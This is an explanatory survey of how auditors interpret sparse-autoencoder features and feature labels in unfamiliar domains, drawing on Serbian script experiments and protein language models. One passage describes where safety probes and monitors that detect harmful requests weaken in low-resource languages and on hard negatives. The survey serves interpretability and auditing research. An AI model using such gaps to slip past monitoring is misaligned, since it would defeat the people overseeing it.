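# Auditing model internals in domains where the auditors lack expertise

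## How auditors read a model's internals, and where knowledge of the subject enters

Auditing a model's internals means examining the numbers an AI model computes while producing an answer, to find out what the model represents and how it reaches its outputs. The auditor can be a person or a program. An auditor might check whether a medical classifier responds to the disease or to some accident of its training data, or look for things a protein model has learned that biochemists have not. In both cases, the auditor has to examine a pattern inside the model and identify what it represents.

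How hard it is to see what a set of examples has in common depends on the subject. Almost anyone can do it with twenty sentences that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Far fewer people can do it with twenty protein sequences, chess positions or sentences of Serbian, and training in interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside) does not supply the missing knowledge. An auditor without that knowledge may miss the pattern or give it a plausible but wrong name, and the usual tests of a name do not always catch the mistake.

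### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron. On the standard view, looking for what makes a single neuron's activation large is a poor way to interpret the model, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

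In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead assumed that the model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. They also assumed that it has room for more directions than neurons, because the directions need only be nearly at right angles to one another. To recover the directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

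Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature either fires with some positive strength or stays silent. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

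$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant. Training looks for values that make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total amount of firing, so training favours solutions in which few features fire at once; $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ long. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features at each token. For example, Delisle and Tan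 (2026) keep 64 in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them fired at any one token. Feature number 31,164,353 fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Training produces only the feature's number and direction. Its label, the short description "Golden Gate Bridge", comes from someone who looked at what the feature fires on. The dictionary of features is also incomplete. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an auditor who read every feature would still not have read everything the model computes.

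A feature can fire without mattering to the answer. The direct way to find out is ablation: switch the feature off by setting it to zero, run the model again and see how the output changes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a slightly more general version. They choose a measure $m$ of the output, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" after the words "The teacher", and ask what happens to $m$ when a feature's value changes from $a$ to the value $a'$ that it takes on "The teachers":

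$$\text{effect} = m(a') - m(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Computing the exact difference requires a separate run of the model for every feature. The approximation on the right uses the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as $a$ changes, to estimate the difference for all features at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. This estimate is called an attribution. Setting $a'$ to zero estimates the effect of ablation.

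The features with large effects and the links between them form a circuit. Marks and colleagues traced how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes the verb agree with its subject in sentences that begin "The athlete that the managers like". Some features in the circuit respond to the number of the main subject, some respond to the start of the relative clause, and others raise the probability of singular or plural verbs. The researchers cut the circuit down to 86 nodes so that they could annotate it by hand, and this smaller circuit accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

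Researchers have also used circuits to correct a classifier. It was meant to tell professors from nurses but had come to rely on gender, which matched profession perfectly in its training data. A person read through the features in the circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The procedure needs someone who can recognise what a feature represents, which any adult can do for gender but few could do for the way a laboratory stains its tissue slides.

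### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read 34 million features, so a language model usually writes the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), applying it to neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-4 received texts on which a neuron had fired and wrote an explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of a text, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real values. The OpenAI team released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and said that the vast majority scored poorly, with a little over 1,000 reaching 0.8 or more. The team also suggested that some neurons may represent single concepts for which humans have no word, a possibility that matters when auditing unfamiliar subjects. A few months later,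 *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported that even the most confident of these explanations had high error rates and that the neurons had little of the causal effect the explanations implied.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the version of the procedure that much later work follows. They run the model over ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature fired, and note how strongly it fired. They then give the passages to a second language model, the automated labeler, and instruct it to describe the common pattern briefly. In 2024, this cost about $200 for a million features.

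The choice of passages affects the label. For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led the labeler to "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. Passages from the feature's whole activation range led to a broader and better label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". For another feature, the strongest passages produced a sensible label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample produced a nearly meaningless one about prepositions and articles.

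The main way to compare labels is the detection test. A judge, typically another language model, is given the label and a shuffled set of passages and predicts which ones the feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues use 100 firing and 100 silent passages per feature. Their labels typically score around 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for labels assigned to features at random. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses only fourteen passages, ten random ones and four on which the feature fires.

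The intruder test measures how interpretable a feature is without using a written label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and the judge has to pick the odd one out. Across 56 features from a small language model, the human judges, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated closely with the human scores (rank correlation 0.85). Because the test uses no label, a bad description can't make a feature look uninterpretable. The judge still needs to know the subject, though. These features came from a model of ordinary text, and a judge who cannot tell one protein family from another would presumably see little difference between five protein sequences.

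Newer systems automate more of this. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating language model that directs one agent to extract features and another to explain them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a quality filter whose instructions warn the judging model against vague labels such as "things", "terms" or "important words". This helps with obviously vague labels, but no list of forbidden words would catch a label that seems precise to an outsider and is vague by the standards of the subject.

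### An invented example

Suppose an auditor runs a model on 1,000 passages of scientific text, 200 of which are about proteins. One feature fires on 40 passages. All 40 are among the 200, and they describe proteins that fold around a zinc ion, though few of them use the technical name for this, "zinc finger". (The feature and all the numbers are invented.)

An auditor who knows no biochemistry reads the passages on which the feature fires, sees proteins in all of them and labels the feature "proteins". This label is a poor description of when the feature fires. It applies to 200 passages, but the feature fires on only 40 of them, a precision of 0.2. Its recall, the share of firing passages that it covers, is 1.0.

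A detection test of the label uses 20 firing passages and 20 silent ones drawn at random. The judge predicts "fires" for every protein passage, so it gets all 20 firing passages right. Of the 960 silent passages in the collection, 160 are about proteins, or one in six, so the judge will wrongly predict "fires" for about three of the 20 silent ones. It therefore gets roughly 37 out of 40 right, or 92%, which gives the auditor good reason to be satisfied with the label.

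Suppose instead that the silent passages all come from the 160 about proteins. These are hard negatives, silent examples chosen because they resemble the firing ones. The judge labels all 40 passages "fires" and scores 50%, no better than chance.

A biochemist might have written "zinc-finger proteins" instead. Hypothetically, this label predicts firing on 42 passages and is right on 38 of them, and the four mistakes are on passages about other proteins.

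| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection, random silent passages | Detection, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "proteins" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 92% | 50% |
| "zinc-finger proteins" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 97% | 96% |

The two labels differ by five points with random passages, a gap that a small test could easily miss, and by 46 points with hard negatives. The harder test exposes the bad label but does not produce the good one, which someone who has never heard of zinc fingers is unlikely to propose.

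Real features show the same effect to a lesser degree. Delisle and Tan tested labels for randomly chosen features in eight language models, using as hard negatives passages on which a similar feature fires but the labeled one does not. They report the probability that the judge rates a passage on which the feature fires above one on which it does not, so guessing would score 0.5. When one language model wrote the labels and another judged, the score fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 with random negatives to between 0.64 and 0.71 with hard ones. Paulo and colleagues had already explained that random negatives are too easy because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage on which a feature does not fire rarely contains even the relevant word, let alone the same word in a different sense.

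### Where the auditor's knowledge acts as a filter

The zinc-finger example covers only the step of naming a feature, but the auditor's knowledge of the subject also matters before and after that step. It limits which inputs they feed the model, which features they look at, which labels they think of, and which checks they think to run.

Inputs come first because an auditor can only see a feature fire on something the model has processed. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of features never fired over ten million tokens of web text. The share fell to 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a sample of features from Pythia-160M, of which 258 fired at least once on a broad mixture of text and 215 on Wikipedia. For general text, an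 auditor can fix this by using more of it, but in a specialised field the auditor has to know what kinds of case exist before noticing that the collection lacks one. For example, if the 1,000 passages had contained no zinc fingers, the zinc-finger feature would have looked dead.

The auditor then has to choose which features to examine. Ranking them by ablation or attribution relies less on personal judgement, but the rankings can be unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 by how much damage ablation did and found that 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random initialisation, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This happens because each training run reconstructs a few extremely large activation values with a different, essentially arbitrary set of features. They propose a correction, though it was hardly necessary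 for the two Gemma 2 models they tested. Ranking by label score is no more reliable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew fresh examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, even though detection was the most stable overall of the four scores they compared. Auditors therefore still have to choose for themselves, and people tend to stop at features they recognise. Templeton and colleagues say they chose their showcase features because they had straightforward interpretations. In an unfamiliar field, few features are straightforward for the auditor to interpret, and the auditor may mistake an important one for noise.

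Features get mislabelled in familiar domains too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The better label named the programming language Dart and some specific objects in Dart code. A reader who has never seen Dart would take the passages that do activate the feature for web development instructions and see no reason to look further.

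The last step is to check the label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature of the open model Llama 3.1 with the automatic label "references to coffee". The feature fires on "coffee" but also on "coffin", because it responds to the string "coff". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Another feature, labeled as responding to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on photographic exposure. These checks take a minute to run but are hard to think of. An English speaker can think of testing "coffin" only because they already know the word. A geneticist would think of the equivalent near-miss in a DNA sequence, but probably nobody else would.

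The losses from each filter compound, so doing well at one does not make up for doing badly at another. Even an excellent check cannot recover a feature that nobody looked at, and a broad collection of inputs helps little if auditors label every interesting feature "proteins".

### Coarse labels from people who know the subject

It would be convenient if ignorance explained all coarse labels. It does not. In May 2026, McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 labels that Marks and colleagues had written by hand for features of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels between them, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, do not add up to 722 even after removing the one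 duplicate the paper mentions, so the decimal places deserve little weight.)

McCann also expresses the loss in bits. Telling 722 features apart takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the labels supply about 6.65. A label therefore narrows the choice, in effect, to about seven features.

The people who wrote these labels knew English grammar and could see the full pattern of firing. Some had even recorded finer distinctions. Features labeled "plural nouns" carry notes such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific and coding contexts", which the label omits. The labels leave out such details partly because they are short, averaging about three words, and perhaps partly because of their purpose, since "plural nouns" is arguably specific enough for tracing how a verb comes to agree with its subject. McCann concedes that a model can represent the same concept in several layers, so some of the repetition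 may be correct, and the figure of 82.1% is not an error rate. It does mean that specific labels require not only knowledge of the subject but also someone who wants them and uses a test that rewards them.

The ordinary detection test does not give higher scores to labels that distinguish a feature from similar ones. McCann proves that if two features share a label and fire on the same test passages, they must receive the same score. The proof is nearly trivial, but it means that a high score cannot show that a label picks out one feature rather than a hundred. McCann proposes a stricter variant of hard negatives, in which the judge must use the label to separate passages on which the feature fires from passages on which a named, similar feature fires instead. McCann also expects labels from language models to overlap even more than the human ones, a reasonable guess that the study did not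 test.

Researchers who audit models in fields they do not know have tried three remedies. They have asked domain experts, such as pathologists or native speakers, to examine and name the features. They have used annotation databases, which are curated records of expert knowledge about the items in a field, and programs that check proposed labels mechanically. They have also used language models to label features automatically, because a model may have been trained on a good deal of text about a subject the auditor never studied.

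## Feature labels that fail in Serbian

Serbian speakers use two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic. The word for "skier" is "skijaš" in one and "скијаш" in the other. A fixed table of letters converts either spelling into the other without loss, so a program can change the script of a Serbian text without changing its words, grammar or meaning. Few languages allow this. Translation changes the words as well as the script, and Hindi or Chinese respelled by a program in Latin letters looks unlike most of a model's training data. If a feature fires on a Serbian sentence in one alphabet but not in the other, the sentence's meaning cannot be the cause.

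Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to check feature labels from public catalogues. An auditor who monitors a model with a feature labeled "violent content" will expect the feature to fire on violent content in any language. If it fails in Serbian, an auditor who reads only English is unlikely to notice.

### 300 sentences in four versions

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Karne paired each of these four versions with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian.

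The model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and the SAEs were public ones with 16,384 features per layer. For each text $s$, Karne recorded the set $F(s)$ of features that fire at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. At layer 31 this set has 22 members on average. The Jaccard index measures how much two such sets overlap, as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either:

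$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

Suppose an English sentence activates features 3, 8, 15, 21 and 40, and its Russian translation activates 8, 15, 21 and 77. The two sentences share three of the six features, so the index is 0.5.

The same Serbian sentence written in two alphabets had an average feature overlap of 0.73 across the model's layers. An English sentence and its rewording overlapped by 0.63, and Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic, by 0.50. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, overlapped by 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. For sets of 22 features, 0.39 means about 12 shared features and 0.13 means about five.

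The comparison with unrelated sentences matters because some features fire on things nearly all sentences contain. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of the multilingual model BLOOM, traced most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages to features that detect punctuation and parentheses. Such features would raise Karne's 0.13 as well as the 0.39, so they cannot explain the difference. Some features do respond to the same meaning in different languages, and it is reasonable to label them by that meaning.

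### Counting the misses

Karne then collected every case in which a feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia's labeling pipeline, which covered four of the layers. Claude Sonnet was the main labeler and Gemini Flash Lite the second. Another language model sorted the labels, and Karne kept the features whose labels described content rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language.

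Each case is a pair $(i, s)$ of a feature and a sentence. Call the collection of pairs $P$, and let $s_c$ be the sentence in version $c$, for example Serbian Cyrillic. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature stays silent on that version:

$$\mathrm{MR}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\,i \notin F(s_c)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If one feature has four sentences in the collection and another has six, there are ten feature-sentence pairs. If the first feature does not activate on one of its sentences in Cyrillic and the second does not activate on two, the Cyrillic miss rate is 30%. If there are two misses in Latin script, the Latin miss rate is 20% and the Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio is 1.5.

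The measured rates, for features that Claude Sonnet labeled, were these:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the deepest tested, the average rate for the two Serbian versions is 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian one. The features still partly track the content, since they stay silent about 95% of the time on unrelated Serbian sentences. The ratio between the rates for the two alphabets is indistinguishable from 1 at layer 16, but at layer 53 its 95% confidence interval is 1.23 to 1.48. The ratio also grows with depth in smaller models of the same family, reaching 1.18 with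 one billion parameters and 1.33 with 12 billion.

One feature behind these figures is number 4327 at layer 40, which Claude Sonnet labeled "Olympic athletes" and Gemini labeled "Olympic athletes and comebacks". It fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian with Latin letters, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another feature, which both labelers called "diseases and conditions", fails to fire on a sentence about infectious diseases only when it is in Serbian with Latin letters.

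### Why the label gives no warning

An auditor who looks up feature 4327 will find an English label and a list of the passages that activate it most strongly. If the label fits those passages, the auditor will see nothing wrong, because the list doesn't include passages where the feature should have fired and did not. A detection test on more text of the same kind would not reveal these misses either, because they occur on text that the test leaves out. Even an auditor who came across the Cyrillic sentence would need to know some Serbian to see that it is about a skier.

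With matched translations, however, an auditor who can't read Serbian can still count misses. The auditor only needs assurance that the sentences mean the same thing, and Karne got this from native speakers for the paraphrases.

Two native speakers of each language judged 200 sentence pairs apiece, with 100 pairs in common. They checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and read naturally, and rewrote it if it failed on either count. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases unchanged and 90.7% of the Russian ones, but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones. Of the 88 Serbian paraphrases that needed correction, 74 had changed the meaning. All 88 had passed an automatic check for similarity in meaning, so the check missed a change in meaning in about a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases.

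That fraction is somewhat uncertain, because the two Serbian speakers made the same decision on 77 of their 100 common pairs. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was a moderate 0.63, compared with 0.87 for Russian and 1.0 for English. Karne kept a correction if either speaker asked for one. Only one speaker did so for 23 pairs, and both did for 14. Most corrections were small, with a median of two or three changed words.

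The Serbian miss rates in the table come from the professional translations, so they do not depend directly on this work. The native speakers made a second test possible, on the corrected Serbian paraphrases. The miss rates at layer 53 were 24.8% in Latin letters and 33.6% in Cyrillic, almost the same as in the table, so odd phrasing in the professional translations is unlikely to have caused the misses. The native speakers judged sentences but did not name features or judge labels, so the study shows what they add to the test material but not whether they would have written better labels.

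### The labeler or the feature

The ratios between the alphabets were nearly identical with the two labelers, 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53. Karne takes this as evidence that the fault lies in the features rather than in either labeler. The conclusion about firing is sound, but the agreement adds little support for it, because two bad labelers would have agreed just as well. A miss depends on whether the feature fires, which the label's wording doesn't affect. Labels only decide which features enter the collection, and the ratios hardly changed when Karne left out that filter.

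Karne's inspection of 60 individual misses is more informative. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the missed sentence contained the labeled concept in only 58%, even counting partial matches. In the remaining 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept at all. In one published example, the feature is labeled "emergency preparedness", and the sentence it misses in Cyrillic is about negotiators and some prisoners' unclear demands.

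Some features therefore have a narrower range than their labels suggest, as with the skier. Other labels cover only part of what makes the feature fire, even in English. This is a labeling error, and a labeler that sees only the passages on which a feature fires most strongly is prone to it, as happened with the "buffer" feature in the previous section. The 60 cases can't be used alone to correct the miss rate, because that would require inspecting the sentences on which the features did fire in Serbian in the same way. Karne was also the only annotator and knew which alphabet each feature had missed.

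### How far the result holds

The fourfold gap between Serbian and English probably overstates the real difference. Karne selected features that fired on an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, then tested them on an English paraphrase and the Russian original. A feature chosen for firing on a text is likely to fire on a rewording of it, so the test favored English and Russian over Serbian. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper bound. Selecting features on English and Serbian and testing them on Russian would show how much of the gap comes from the selection. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this problem, because Karne used neither Serbian version to select features, and it is the most trustworthy result in the study.

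Karne also has the weakness of reading features only at the last token. The "Olympic athletes" feature might fire on the Cyrillic word for "skier" but be inactive by the end of the sentence. Karne would count that as a miss, but an auditor who scans every token would see it.

Karne also suggests that a more general feature could fire instead on less familiar text, so that the model still represents the content but the labeled feature does not. Something similar happens in English. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes absorption, in which a "math" feature doesn't fire because a more specific "algebra" feature has fired. Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new English texts resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half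 of the new texts or fewer. Human raters found 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples. Some features therefore fail to fire on relevant text even in the language of their label, and part of what Karne measured in Serbian may be a worse form of the same problem.

Karne attributes the worsening to uneven training data. English accounts for 40–45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put Serbian use at about 70% Latin letters and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, but four versions of 300 sentences cannot rule out other causes. One possible cause is how the model splits words into tokens, since the same Serbian text takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin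 letters. Karne found that this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the alphabets, but that calculation used the Jaccard index averaged over all layers, not the misses at layer 53, where the gap is widest.

The growth with depth fits other research on which layers determine a model's output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied activations from translations that a smaller Gemma 3 model did well into ones it did badly, one layer at a time. In this 34-layer model, a default towards English appeared at layers 15 and 16, the content of the sentence became transferable at layer 17, and the particular output language settled around layer 24. If late layers prepare words in a particular language, their features may well depend more on the form of the text, though this is still a conjecture for Karne's features.

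Karne did not switch off any of the missed features, so we don't know how much they affect the model's answers. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about features chosen because they fire in several languages. In each of two Gemma models, they found 22 candidate features for starting a translation that recurred across four combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. Only one per model consistently improved translations when amplified and generally harmed them when switched off. That feature worked in nearly all of 23 settings, including some with Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese.

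### Features tied to one language or script

Karne studied features that ought to ignore language. Other researchers have gone looking for features that depend on it. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often each feature of a small Llama model fires in each of 15 languages. They scaled these frequencies to sum to one, giving shares $p_k$, and computed the entropy

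$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero for a feature that fires in a single language and about 2.7 for one that fires equally in all of them. They added thresholds that keep only features active throughout one language and at most half as often in any other. Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers.

GPT-4.1 labeled all 540 features for about $5, and scoring the labels cost another $45. At the rates Karne reports, the six native speakers together cost between $750 and $1,200. GPT-4.1's labels reached a median detection score of 0.75, in line with what Paulo and colleagues had found for ordinary features. Their average precision was 0.85, but their recall was only 0.64. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to labels that reflect the strongest examples, which come from one or a few languages, and miss the weaker ones. The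 strongest examples can even come from the wrong language. One feature that qualified as specific to Japanese also fires strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words, so a labeler that saw mostly those pieces would describe a Bulgarian feature.

Script affects features of this kind more than Karne's overlap of 0.73 would suggest. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a program to respell Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, then identified the language-specific features again. The new sets mostly overlapped with the old ones by less than 0.3, and hardly at all with the English ones. The two studies are compatible because Verma and colleagues compared only features selected for being specific to a language, while Karne compared every feature that fired, including those that respond to meaning. Serbian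 is also commonly written in Latin letters, whereas machine-respelled Hindi partly tests how a model handles strange text.

### Languages further from English

English, Russian and Serbian are a narrow sample of languages. Karne counts two language families, but these are the Germanic and Slavic branches of one family, Indo-European. None of the studies here repeated the label test on a distant language, but there is related evidence from several such languages.

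*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence from slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. Native speakers chose words with both a literal and a slang sense, like "fire" and "sick" in English, a task that is difficult for anyone who learned the language from a textbook. At each of two layers, the researchers listed the 100 features per language that most favoured the slang sense. Only 9 features at one layer and 10 at the other were on all three lists, and more than 200 were on just one. But amplifying or suppressing these shared features together changed how formal the model's writing was in all three languages and in six others, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic.

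The evidence on safety monitoring conflicts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's activations already separate harmful from harmless requests in languages with little training data, but the model fails to act on the difference. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that prompts in such languages are only weakly connected to the model's English representation of harm, though its evidence is correlational.

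Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, show that a test's result can depend heavily on the harmless requests it uses. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise harmful requests in English, then tested it in nine other languages. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one. When the harmless requests came from an unrelated source, the probe scored 0.998 in Telugu, 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. When they were hard negatives, worded similarly to the harmful requests as in the zinc-finger example, the scores fell to 0.791, 0.786 and 0.561, while French stayed at 0.993.

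The requests were machine-translated, so poor translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda translated them back into English, and the results matched the originals about equally well for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese. Yet the probe lost 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so translation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, translating back is an automatic check, and in Karne's study native speakers found changed meanings in about a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases that had passed an automatic check. The number of tokens per word accounts for roughly half of the remaining link between scarce training data and the loss, but with nine languages it is hard to separate the effect of tokens per word from that of scarce data.

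## Protein models labelled from a database

An auditor who cannot read Serbian can ask someone who does, but nobody reads proteins that fluently. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each amino acid as a letter. The sequence of human insulin, for example, begins MALWMRLLPLLA. A biochemist might spot one or two well-known patterns from the letters of an unfamiliar protein alone, but would normally compare the sequence with its relatives, look at the folded shape and search the literature.

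A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences alone. ESM-2, a widely studied family of these models, was trained on UniRef50, a large public collection of sequences. At each step the training program hides about 15% of the amino acids, and the model predicts them from the rest. The training data doesn't include labels for what a protein does or how it folds, but evolution leaves traces of both in the sequences. For example, when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other across related species. A model that has learned this pattern can use one amino acid to predict the other.

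Features are hard to interpret from a protein's sequence of letters because amino acids that are far apart in the sequence can be close together once the protein folds. The enzyme subtilisin, for example, cuts other proteins using three amino acids, at positions 137, 168 and 325 of its precursor. They sit side by side in the folded enzyme, but in the sequence they are a D, an H and an S with dozens of letters between them. A feature that fired on exactly these three would look random to anyone reading the sequence.

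Auditors of protein models have used expert annotations from Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the protein database UniProt. Its curators read the literature and record details such as which stretches of a protein form a known domain (a part that folds as a unit) and which amino acids bind a metal. If a model feature activates where the curators marked a zinc finger, a program can label the feature "zinc finger" even if none of the auditors know what a zinc finger is.

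### How a feature gets a Swiss-Prot label

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 features for each layer, then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts in 50,000 proteins. They posted the work in December 2024, and it later appeared in *Nature Methods*.

The obvious score is F1, which combines precision and recall, but features are often much narrower than the concepts. Feature 7653 fires on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test proteins contain 45 of these domains, and the feature fires on two amino acids in each and nowhere else. Its precision is therefore 1. But the domains are long, about 8,200 amino acids in total, so firing on 90 of them gives a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of 0.02. Simon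 and Zou avoided this by counting precision in amino acids and recall in domains:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firing amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all firing amino acids}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one firing amino acid}}{\text{all domains}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Feature 7653 now has a recall of 45/45 and an F1 of 1. If it instead missed five of the domains and fired on 30 amino acids elsewhere, its precision would be 80/110 (0.73), its recall 40/45 (0.89), and its F1 0.80. Simon and Zou tried five firing thresholds for each feature and concept, kept the best score, and counted a match if F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of their data.

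Individual neurons produced at most 46 matches per layer, covering 15 concepts, while SAE features produced up to 2,548, covering 143. These 2,548 matches are probably pairs of a feature and a concept, since one feature can match several concepts. Simon and Zou describe them as 2,548 features, but that would be a quarter of a layer's dictionary, and they also report that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of features.

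Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the procedure. Hundreds of features still matched a single kind of amino acid, but none matched a biological concept, so the biological labels depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. The labels may also depend somewhat on the choice of SAE. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot. This selection favours SAEs that divide up proteins the way Swiss-Prot's curators do.

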